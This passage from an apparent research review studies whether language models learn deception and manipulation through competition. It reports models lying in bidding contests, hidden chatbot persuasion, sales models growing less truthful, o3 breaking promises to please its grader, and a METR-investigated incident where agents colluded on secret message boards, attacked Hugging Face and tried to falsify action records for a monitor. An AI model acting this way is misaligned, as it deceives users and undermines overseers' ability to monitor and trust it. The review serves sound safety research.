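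Practice with a more persuasive AI didn't help much either. The coached debaters could talk to the AI, reread their old conversations with notes on how much each had shifted the listener's opinion, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance.

The AI's main advantage was speed. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the same length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. So the AI won by supplying more information, with no sign that it better understood what would convince a particular listener.

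Even a draw with coached champions is strong evidence against the view that competitive training is strictly necessary, at least for persuasion by text. As far as outsiders know, the models reached that level without competing against other persuaders. But they had read far more arguments than any debater has, so the result doesn't show whether their skill came from general capability or second-hand experience.

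Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether conversation could persuade people to donate money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either conversation. The political effects also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

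It is hard to say whether the AI persuaded people honestly. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether the listener thought it had lied was only 0.05. Someone who receives 37 claims in about a quarter of an hour can't check most of them. If the number of claims alone makes a case seem strong, the persuader is exploiting the listener's judgement even if every claim is true. But a listener who receives more claims is also more likely to hear a good argument, and the experiments can't separate these explanations.

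### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all of these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot brings up its own topic during everyday use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs.

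Another group used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy. That conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support by one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden argument had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

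Hiding the purpose is manipulative even if the arguments are sound, because users can't take into account a motive they don't know about. It was also ineffective here. The chatbot never mentioned the policy to four in ten users in the hidden-argument group, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. When the policy did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many conversations that mentioned the policy as users with the fewest openings, but their views changed no more than the others' did.

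The two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were persuasive enough to have large effects in a separate experiment, where they argued openly about the same policy. Influencing someone secretly over several weeks requires other skills, such as creating opportunities to persuade and avoiding suspicion. The chatbot wasn't especially good at this. Its users rated it slightly more biased than users of the normal chatbot rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it.

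Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and no training in persuasion, so they didn't test how persuasive a determined company could make it. A company could reward a chatbot for changing users' minds without their noticing. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch hidden persuasion by checking whether a chatbot starts giving more political answers to the same questions.

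## Training experiments that add competition

Most studies test finished language models, and outsiders can't tell whether those models have already been trained against rivals. Several research groups have instead trained a model in competition and compared its behaviour before and after. This is closer to the ideal experiment, but the behaviour can change for reasons other than learning.

Competitive incentives can change a model's behavior without any training. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models write short persuasive essays in a group debate. When they told the models that there could be only one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform, a score for exaggeration, insults, alarmism and flattery rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and average factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models received no training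 between the two versions. A model that lies more after being trained in a contest may therefore be responding to the stakes rather than to anything it learned. To find out, an experimenter has to test the untrained model with the same stakes.

The other factor is the presence of other agents. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a simulated trading job and an illegal insider tip. Some worked alone and some in teams of three with a shared goal and no rivals. The models made the trade, hid the reason for it and kept up the deception under questioning in 31.0% of runs when alone and 62.2% in teams. Nearly all of the increase came from teams making the illegal trade more often. Once they had made the trade, about 88% of single agents and 91% of teams kept up the lie. So working with other agents can increase misconduct even without competition.

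### Bidders that revise their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which two bidders compete for a contract. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is a junior developer who would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other is a senior developer who needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders tell it. A second copy of GPT-4o acts as an auditor and compares the bidders' statements with the private facts.

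Six models played the bidders. When their instructions didn't mention lying, they told at least one lie in 84% to 94% of sessions in which each bidder sent a single message. The models were therefore inclined to lie before any practice in the contest. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models lie in ordinary work, because in a scenario like the online shop, neither bidder can honestly offer what the client wants.

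Ying and colleagues then let one bidder review a session, including its rival's moves and the result, and rewrite its own instructions. The model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, stayed the same. The results for two of the models were:

| Model and instructions | Contracts won | Sessions with a lie | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, lying allowed | 12% → 56% | 94% → 98% | 3.88 → 3.82 |
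| Qwen3-Max, lying not mentioned | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
| GPT-5, lying allowed | 8% → 46% | 98% → 96% | 3.58 → 3.84 |
| GPT-5, lying not mentioned | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 |

These results separate the tendency to lie from the skill of lying well. Permission to lie made the bidders lie somewhat more often but hardly helped them win. Revising their instructions helped them win more but barely changed how much they lied. After the revision, Qwen lied in slightly more sessions and made slightly fewer false claims per session, but won more than four times as many contracts. The simplest explanation is that it learned to tell more convincing lies, which would fit the view that practice improves an ability the model already has.

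However, a bidder can win more often by writing a better proposal around the same lies. Ying and colleagues did not test the revised proposals with the false claims removed. In a smaller experiment with ten scenarios, they told some bidders not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest under this advice, but the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session from it, compared with fewer than four from bidders that had revised their instructions freely. Its wins are therefore weak evidence that honesty can win. Ying and colleagues take the higher count as a sign that honest bidders need more elaborate rhetoric, even though they define it as a count of false claims.

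The win rates also have problems. The "before" figures come from the single-message contests, where Qwen won 12% as the first bidder and 2% as the second. The client apparently hired neither bidder most of the time. In longer debates, the two bidders' win rates always add up to 100%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the client becoming more willing to hire someone, but the rival's results after the revision, which would settle this, are missing. The paper also reports that 70% of Qwen's messages and 94% of its sessions contained a lie, but these shares must be equal if each bidder sends one message per session.

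Human checks make it less of a problem that GPT-4o served as both client and auditor. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time, and their judgements of which messages were deceptive closely matched the auditor's. But every bidder had to persuade the same model, so the bidders may have learned what persuades GPT-4o rather than how to deceive clients in general.

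Ying and colleagues go furthest beyond their evidence when they call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, a rare newcomer using a different one does worse. Testing this would take a population of liars, some honest newcomers and many rounds of selection. The experiment had one round of revision, and only one of the two bidders revised, so it doesn't meet the definition of competitive social training either. The client also never finds out that a bidder lied. In McNally and Jackson's model of cheating animals, deceivers stopped spreading when their partners got better at catching them. Clients might have the same effect if they learned which bidders missed their deadlines.

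### Training on what sells

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models' weights. They had a small model write two sales pitches for each of 1,024 real products. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who chose between the two pitches, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning one. They did the same with campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The table shows results from a version of the training in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The last column gives the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to misrepresent the product or spread disinformation.

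| Model and task | Wins against its untrained self | False messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

Five of the six rates of false messages rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make small changes look large. The 14% rise in Llama's misrepresentation amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. When El and Zou ran the same check three times on the untrained model, the results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so a rise this small could easily be noise. Qwen's social media posts are much stronger evidence, since the number containing disinformation rose from about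 17 to 49 in 1,024.

The results also depended on how the simulated audience was described. El and Zou repeated the training with people described by age, income and education instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales still rose on average, but disinformation in elections didn't.

It isn't clear whether the false claims won people over. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the improvement in selling was not limited to simulated customers. But they compared whole descriptions, so the result can't show whether they were responding to the false parts.

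In one sales pitch, a model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a social media post, a model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article said at least 78. Either could be strategic deception or an ordinary mistake. To help distinguish the two, El and Zou could have checked whether the model still claimed the case was silicone when the customer could also see the product description.

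The rivals in this experiment were two drafts by the same model, and the customers never learned to distrust it. This training rewards approval, much like the persuasion training in Hackenburg's experiments, which had no competitor. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that rewarding sales, votes or attention can make a model less truthful, but it doesn't show that an adapting opponent adds to this effect.

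### Transfer from simple games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game, so its opponent adapted as it learned.

After 400 rounds of self-play training on several games, a small Qwen model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while training the model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised it to only 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent also improved reasoning less than self-play did. One model trained this way went from winning none of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less, probably because it had found weaknesses specific to Gemini.

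This supports Ngo's expectation that competition can raise general capability, but the size of the effect is less certain. The Qwen model had only been pretrained, and models that had already learned to follow instructions or solve reasoning problems gained just 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points from the same games. Much of the Qwen model's larger gain may have come from skills that any further training would provide, such as working through a problem in an orderly way. The experiment also didn't include a model that practised alone on puzzles of increasing difficulty for comparison.

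Liu and colleagues tested transfer to deception as well. In Truth and Deception, a game none of the models had trained on, one player tries to persuade the other to pick the wrong one of two statements. The models played against Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Training after pretraining | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Ordinary instruction training | 75.5% |
| Self-play at tic-tac-toe | 79.9% |
| Self-play at Kuhn poker | 81.6% |
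| Self-play at the trading game | 82.8% |
| Self-play at all three | 84.0% |

Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information and gives players no reason to lie, but practising it gave the model most of the improvement that all three games gave together. Ordinary instruction training, which as far as outsiders know involved no rivals, gave about three quarters of the three-game improvement. Transfer therefore seems to run both ways, with practice at a bluffing game improving general reasoning and training in general skills improving play in a game of deception. The small extra gain from poker and trading may come from practice with hidden information, but it could also be chance. Like the Blood on the Clocktower ratings, these win rates combine skill at lying with skill at catching liars.

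### Learning to accuse

Among Us is a computer game in which an imposter secretly kills the other players, called crewmates. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to play a text version with four crewmates and one imposter.

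Rewarding the crewmates only for winning gave them little information about which messages had helped. The researchers therefore also trained them to predict who the imposter was, and rewarded each message by how much it increased the other crewmates' confidence in the right answer. This doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with the simpler reward. The crewmates also learned to lie, sometimes making up evidence to persuade their teammates to vote out the real imposter.

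The crewmates who lied wanted the same result as the teammates they lied to, so this deception didn't require a conflict of interest. The reward measured whether teammates became more confident of the truth, and an invented sighting could raise their confidence as well as a real one. A shared enemy created the need to persuade, but the crewmates could have learned to invent evidence in any task that rewards convincing a colleague.

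The researchers then trained imposters and crewmates in turn, each against earlier versions of the other. The imposters learned to talk like crewmates and to accuse someone else. Untrained imposters also did this, but less often. This again suggests that competition developed an ability the model already had, perhaps from human text or from copying earlier speakers in the same conversation. But Sarkar and colleagues report the behavior as an observation and give no counts for either group.

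When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes settled on a rule of staying silent and voting out whoever spoke. This nearly always worked against an imposter that didn't know the rule. To prevent this, the researchers kept one crewmate from learning. DORA, the Diplomacy program, had the same weakness because it relied on conventions that only its own copies shared.

Training the deceiving side can be harder than training the side that looks for deceivers. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained small models at several hidden-role games. When one model was rewarded only for winning, its results at Werewolf rose to about 88% and then fell to 38%. Of the four Avalon roles they tested, only the Assassin, who can win at the end by identifying a hidden player called Merlin, improved steadily. The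 model in that role learned to say very little during the game and concentrate on the final guess, so competition taught it to read other players rather than mislead them.

Models did learn misdirection when the reward was more specific. In One Night Werewolf, the researchers trained models to play a character who knows who the werewolf is and tries to protect it. They rewarded the model when the other players voted for an innocent player of its choice. All five models got better at this, by 2.1% to 28.7%. The other players never learned to distrust them, so these gains show how well a model can learn to mislead a fixed audience.

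Zhang and colleagues also trained a whole team to play the good side in Werewolf. The team won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine models playing the werewolves. They didn't test whether a trained team of werewolves would do as well against new opponents.

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a model trained with reinforcement learning on three hidden-role games, then tested against a model it hadn't played in training. Training improved its results when it played for the majority, but on the deceiving side it won 37.5% of its games both before and after training. It had apparently learned to fool its training partners without getting better at deceiving others, and the paper suggests that training against more varied opponents might help. Its ratings in separate bluffing games didn't change significantly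 either.

The training did, however, change how the model deceived. In the hidden-role games, it more often accused players it knew were innocent. On AI-LieDar, a test of honesty outside those games, it made fewer outright false statements but more often concealed the truth or gave evasive answers. An evaluator who counted only false statements would conclude that the model had become more honest, even though it may be leaving people with the same false beliefs. These changes in behaviour carried over to other settings more easily than the ability to win did. This matters for Ngo's claim, which is about how competition affects a system's motivations as well as its skills.

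### A second attempt at sabotage

Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a small case of agents practicing deception in AI Village, a project in which AI agents work together with their own computers, lasting memory and a group chat. Twelve agents were building a computer game together. Each secretly rolled a die every morning, and any agent that rolled a 1 had to sneak a picture or mention of an egg into the game that day. The others could vote out a suspected saboteur.

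Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed it without getting caught, each on its second try. The other agents had written programs that searched new code for words related to eggs, and they added to the list of words when they caught someone using a new one. Opus 4.6 got past these programs by drawing an egg shape instead. The two sides adapted to each other, so this is a clearer case of competition than the bidding contests. However, the agents learned by consulting their memories, and their weights didn't change.

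Two successes can't establish Tekofsky's conclusion that practice makes perfect. If agents have the same moderate chance of success every day, some will fail on the first day and succeed on the second without learning anything. Sonnet 4.5 had also refused to sabotage the game on an earlier day, so part of its improvement may have been a greater willingness to try. Die rolls also assigned the saboteur role unevenly, and Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never had to play it.

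## Deception learned without rivals, and the part played by human text

The bidders and sales models in the training experiments could lie before their competitive training began. They had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so their first lies may have drawn on people's experience of rivals. A few older and much simpler systems trained without any text still learned to fool the people who tested them.

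### Playing dead for the examiner

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) collects stories from researchers whose simulated evolution surprised them. One comes from Charles Ofria, who studies small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. He wanted to see how the programs cope with harmful mutations, without mutations that sped up copying complicating the results. His system therefore measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

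The programs stopped getting faster for a while, but then began speeding up again. Ofria found that his test always fed them the same input numbers. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main population. Certain work sped up the programs' copying, and they then evolved to do that work only some of the time. A program that did it half the time had an even chance of passing, and if it passed, it could outbreed its parent. He finally solved the problem by tracking speeds in the main population and deleting any program that became faster than its ancestors.

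These programs had no human examples of deceit to learn from, but they did have rivals. They competed for limited space, and faster programs left more copies. They deceived the test rather than each other, but hiding their speed from the test was useful because speed helped them compete.

A simulated robot hand is a cleaner example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained simulated robots without a hand-written goal. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip in each. A second network learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to do whatever that network scored highly. OpenAI's announcement of the method describes a hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed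 this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The hand was trained without rivals or human text, and the people judging it wanted it to succeed. It needed only a reward based on how things looked and enough attempts to find, by chance, a pose that looked right.

Whether this was strategic deception depends on how much we require of the deceiver. The evaluators formed a false belief, and that belief earned the hand its reward, so a purely functional definition would probably include it. But a hand that understood why the pose worked would change it once the evaluators added a second camera. OpenAI's hand would presumably have kept hovering in the same place until more training taught it another pose. Ofria's programs did behave differently when he tested them, but only in response to particular numbers. When he changed the numbers, no individual program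 came up with a new trick, and one evolved only through many generations of selection.

Both cases are therefore better described as fooling an evaluator than as strategic deception. The distinction makes little difference to an evaluator with one fixed test, since the result is wrong either way. It matters more for what the learner can do next, because a pose that fools one camera is useless against a different observer. Neither system was generally capable, so we can't infer from them what a clever learner would do without rivals or human text.

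### Learning which users to mislead

Language models can learn much more elaborate deception from the same kind of reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained small models to get positive feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking help. When the booking system failed, a model could learn to tell the user the booking had gone through. The user rated the conversation before discovering the truth, so the lie earned a better rating than an apology.

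In another experiment, only 2% of the users would reward manipulation. The models learned to recognise these users and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Unlike the hovering hand, the models changed their behaviour depending on the user, so this is a better candidate for strategic manipulation. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would also see very little of it.

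Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding ordinary safety training and by using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

None of this training involved a rival. The simulated users didn't learn to distrust the model or benefit when it failed, so the experiment shows that feedback can direct and strengthen deception without competition. But the models began with everything they had learned from human text, including what excuses sound like and which people are easy to influence, so the experiment can't show that feedback alone would have produced the deception.

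### Siding with the grader

In many programming tasks, a program grades the model's work. A model that optimizes for doing the job well and one that optimizes for the grader's approval will behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

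They further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, written like news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then behave differently, the size of the difference shows whose wishes the model follows:

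grader gap = rate of *X* when the grader wants *X* and the leadership doesn't − rate of *X* when the leadership wants *X* and the grader doesn't.

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with the leadership.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't finish its task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

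| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it was given any of the documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't make it less honest. The other set had a large effect. Once the model believed that honesty earned the reward, it kept its promise nine times out of ten. It was evidently able to be honest, and whether it was depended on what it believed would be rewarded.

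Cicero's games showed that a broken promise isn't always a lie, but a second test is less ambiguous. In that test, the model would face bad consequences unless it falsified reports for a regulator. Again, the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted.

Training could have made the model more obedient to everyone, so Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about programming style. They compared the grader's preferences with those of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gaps in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives a simple example of the model following the grader over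 the user. When a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not reproduce the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training for the effect to appear. Something particular to OpenAI's training may also have produced the o3 result, but outsiders can't check this. The finding for o3 is strong, but it doesn't show that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

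### Why a lie has to appear before reward can spread it

*Moloch's Bargain* and the user-feedback experiment both rewarded models that could already mislead people. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) helps explain why that starting point matters. It analyzes the reinforcement learning of language models with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait.

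In the simplest case, suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers are misleading and that these earn *d* more reward on average than the others. The pressure to become more misleading is then proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward, which is

*p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Suppose *d* is 0.4. If half of the answers are misleading, the pressure is 0.1. If one in a hundred is misleading, the pressure falls to about 0.004. If none are, the pressure is zero, no matter how much reward a lie would have earned. In a small simulated learner, the equation closely matched how the trait changed, and the trait could not change when no answer displayed it.

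This suggests that human text might supply the first examples of lies, which reward might then reinforce. A poker program that starts by betting at random will sometimes bet on bad cards, so it has bluffs to learn from immediately. But a program that starts by typing random letters would take longer than the age of the universe to produce a convincing excuse, so its first examples almost have to come from somewhere else. Pretraining provides millions of them.

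However, the simulated learner had a fixed list of actions, whereas a real network can combine skills it has practised separately into new behaviour. Soares's argument that harmless parts can add up to deception depends on this. The text may therefore not need to contain complete examples of deceit, as long as it supplies the component skills.

### Why varied training might favour pleasing the grader

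Developers train models on many kinds of task so that their skills carry over to new ones. The same variety could also favour a habit of working out what graders want.

Suppose a developer divides 100,000 practice attempts evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be practiced in 10,000 attempts if there are ten kinds, but in only 100 if there are a thousand. Working out what the grader will check can help on every task, so it can be practiced in all 100,000 attempts either way. For the same budget, more variety therefore makes task-specific tricks harder to learn and favors strategies that work everywhere.

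In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler model, enough variety could make reward-seeking win even if it started out rare, though the rarer it was, the more variety was needed.

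The prediction applies to more than deception. Careful reading and checking one's work also help almost everywhere, so varied training should favour them too. A model that tries to work out what its grader wants may also find that the grader wants honest work.

But the argument complicates any experiment on the effects of rivals. A learner that faces many different opponents also gets more varied practice than one that repeats a fixed task. If it becomes better at reading and misleading others, the variety could be responsible rather than the competition. A fair comparison group would need tasks that are equally varied and difficult.

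### Whether a grader is a rival

If a grader counts as a social opponent, nearly every leading language model has trained against one, and the late version of o3 is not a case of deception learned without rivals. There are good reasons to count it. The grader determines the model's reward, and the model can earn that reward by giving a false impression. Models also seem to treat the grader as someone they must satisfy. On tests designed to reveal this, the two versions of o3 reasoned openly about a grader in 30% to 32% of runs and took actions aimed at one in 39% to 42%, so they sometimes acted on thoughts about a grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues also point to early versions of Claude Opus 4.8, which speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit.

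A program that checks whether code runs, however, has no beliefs that a model could make false, and it gains nothing when the model fails. It usually stays the same while the model improves, so it provides no autocurriculum. Bronson Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, agrees that the grader is not an actual person who approves or disapproves. But he adds that in enough environments there is something close to a single grader, and that models reason about it and look for it.

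A fixed grader does not adapt to the model as a rival would, even if the model imagines it as a person. Developers do adapt when they keep repairing their graders as models find ways around them, although much more slowly than two programs playing poker against each other.

If every grader counted as a rival, the claim that deception requires rivals would hold, but it would be useless because even the question-answering systems that Ngo expected to be safer would have trained among rivals.

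### A coalition formed to cheat

Graders also featured in a striking recent example of language models forming a coalition. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened.

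About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared system. Most of them had tasks that a flaw in the test had made impossible, so they could pass only by cheating. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The agents organised themselves with some skill. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided and passed on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Agents developed conventions for claiming a job or stopping an experiment. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing. METR concluded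 that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. But the group sometimes broke down into conflicts, and it never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

This coalition was easier to hold together than one in Diplomacy. A method of cheating would have helped every member, and no agent's success reduced another's, so they had little reason to betray anyone. The sacrifices were also smaller than they look, because some agents had already seen answers improperly, expected the scorer to disqualify them for it, and so thought they had little left to lose. The incident is good evidence that these models could divide up work and recruit helpers, but little evidence about whether they could maintain an alliance among members who want different things.

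Their deception was strategic in a way the robot hand's was not, because they acted on a theory of what an evaluator would look at and what it would conclude. The agents believed that a model would read the record of their actions to check how they got their answers, so they worked on ways to falsify that record. About 7% of the records METR studied contained small tests of this. The agents were mistaken, as OpenAI ran no such check. In every case METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

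Too little is known about how OpenAI trained the agents to treat this as proof that coalitions need no social training. The agents came from several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and METR agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. METR notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If the messages helped some agents earn rewards, reinforcement learning would have made them more likely to use the boards. The agents may therefore have practised working together, although nothing published shows that they trained against one another.

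METR's numbers are also approximate, because the records were so long that the investigators used AI agents to classify most of them. The main facts don't depend on this classification, but the estimates of how many agents did what could change.

### Learning about minds by reading

The agents at OpenAI had to guess what someone else would notice and believe. Human text is an obvious possible source of that skill. In Santos Paulo's *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (2026), a BBC Science Focus article about the incident, Peta Masters of King's College London answers "Absolutely" when asked whether AI learned to lie by copying humans. She adds that every new paper about models faking obedience gives later models more material on how to do it. This explanation is plausible, but the incident can't confirm it because nobody has a version of the same agents trained without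 such text.

Researchers have studied whether language models acquire a theory of mind, which is one part of the explanation. Kosinski (2024) wrote 40 new false-belief problems for *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. In a typical one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what a person who has only read the label believes is inside. Each problem came in eight versions, including some in which the person knows the truth, and a model got credit only if it answered all eight correctly. The oldest models solved none of the problems, two models from late 2022 and early 2023 each solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

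Ullman (2023) was sceptical of an earlier version of these results. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, he made small changes to the tasks that a person would handle easily. When the bag was transparent, for example, GPT-3.5 still answered that someone looking at it would believe the label. The model had apparently learned how such stories usually go, without keeping track of what the person could see. Kosinski's later controls answer part of this objection, since a model that always predicts a false belief will fail the versions in which no one holds one.

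*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising when a speaker had unknowingly said something hurtful. Further tests suggested that the model could work out what the speaker knew but tended not to commit to an answer. Its low score therefore partly reflected this disposition, much as the number of lies children tell partly reflects their willingness to lie.

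A more serious criticism is that a model may answer questions about beliefs correctly without using those answers to predict behaviour. In *SimpleToM*, Gu and colleagues (2024) described situations such as a shopper picking up a tube of crisps without knowing that the crisps are mouldy. Models nearly always said correctly that she didn't know about the mould, but they were much less reliable at predicting that she would pay for the crisps. A deceiver needs to make such predictions, because a false belief is useful only if it changes what someone does.

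These models are now old, and games are a harder test than stories with one correct answer. GPT-6 Astra relied on predictions of this kind when it sacrificed a teammate in Blood on the Clocktower. A model like that can use other players' beliefs, even if it lacks something a human mind has.

Hagendorff (2024) tested deception itself in *Deception abilities emerged in large language models*. In simple stories where a burglar asks which room holds something valuable, GPT-4 chose the misleading answer 99% of the time. In harder stories, where the other person expected a lie, GPT-4 misled them 71% of the time when it reasoned step by step first. Earlier, weaker models couldn't do this. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, conclude from these results that deceptive ability came with general reasoning ability, without any training signal selecting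 for it.

Hagendorff's tests show that models can learn to create false beliefs without any known practice against opponents. But the results fit the second-hand view just as well as the general-capability view. The stronger models had also learned more from human text, and their developers had trained them on human ratings, which can reward pleasing falsehoods.

The second-hand view also has some support from the adult Nicaraguan signers, who got better at understanding false beliefs after learning more signs for thinking and knowing. If people learn about minds partly from the words others use to describe them, a system trained almost entirely on words could plausibly do the same. But the signers had also spent their lives watching other people act on their beliefs, which a language model has never done.

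### Leaving people out of the data

If human text does supply the skill, developers could try withholding that text. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should seriously consider building advanced AI that knows as little as possible about people. A system that can't predict how its overseers will react will have difficulty manipulating them. Their approval is also better evidence about such a system, because a system that has learned to predict what people approve of may produce work that looks good to them whether or not it is good, just as the robot hand learned a pose that looked like grasping.

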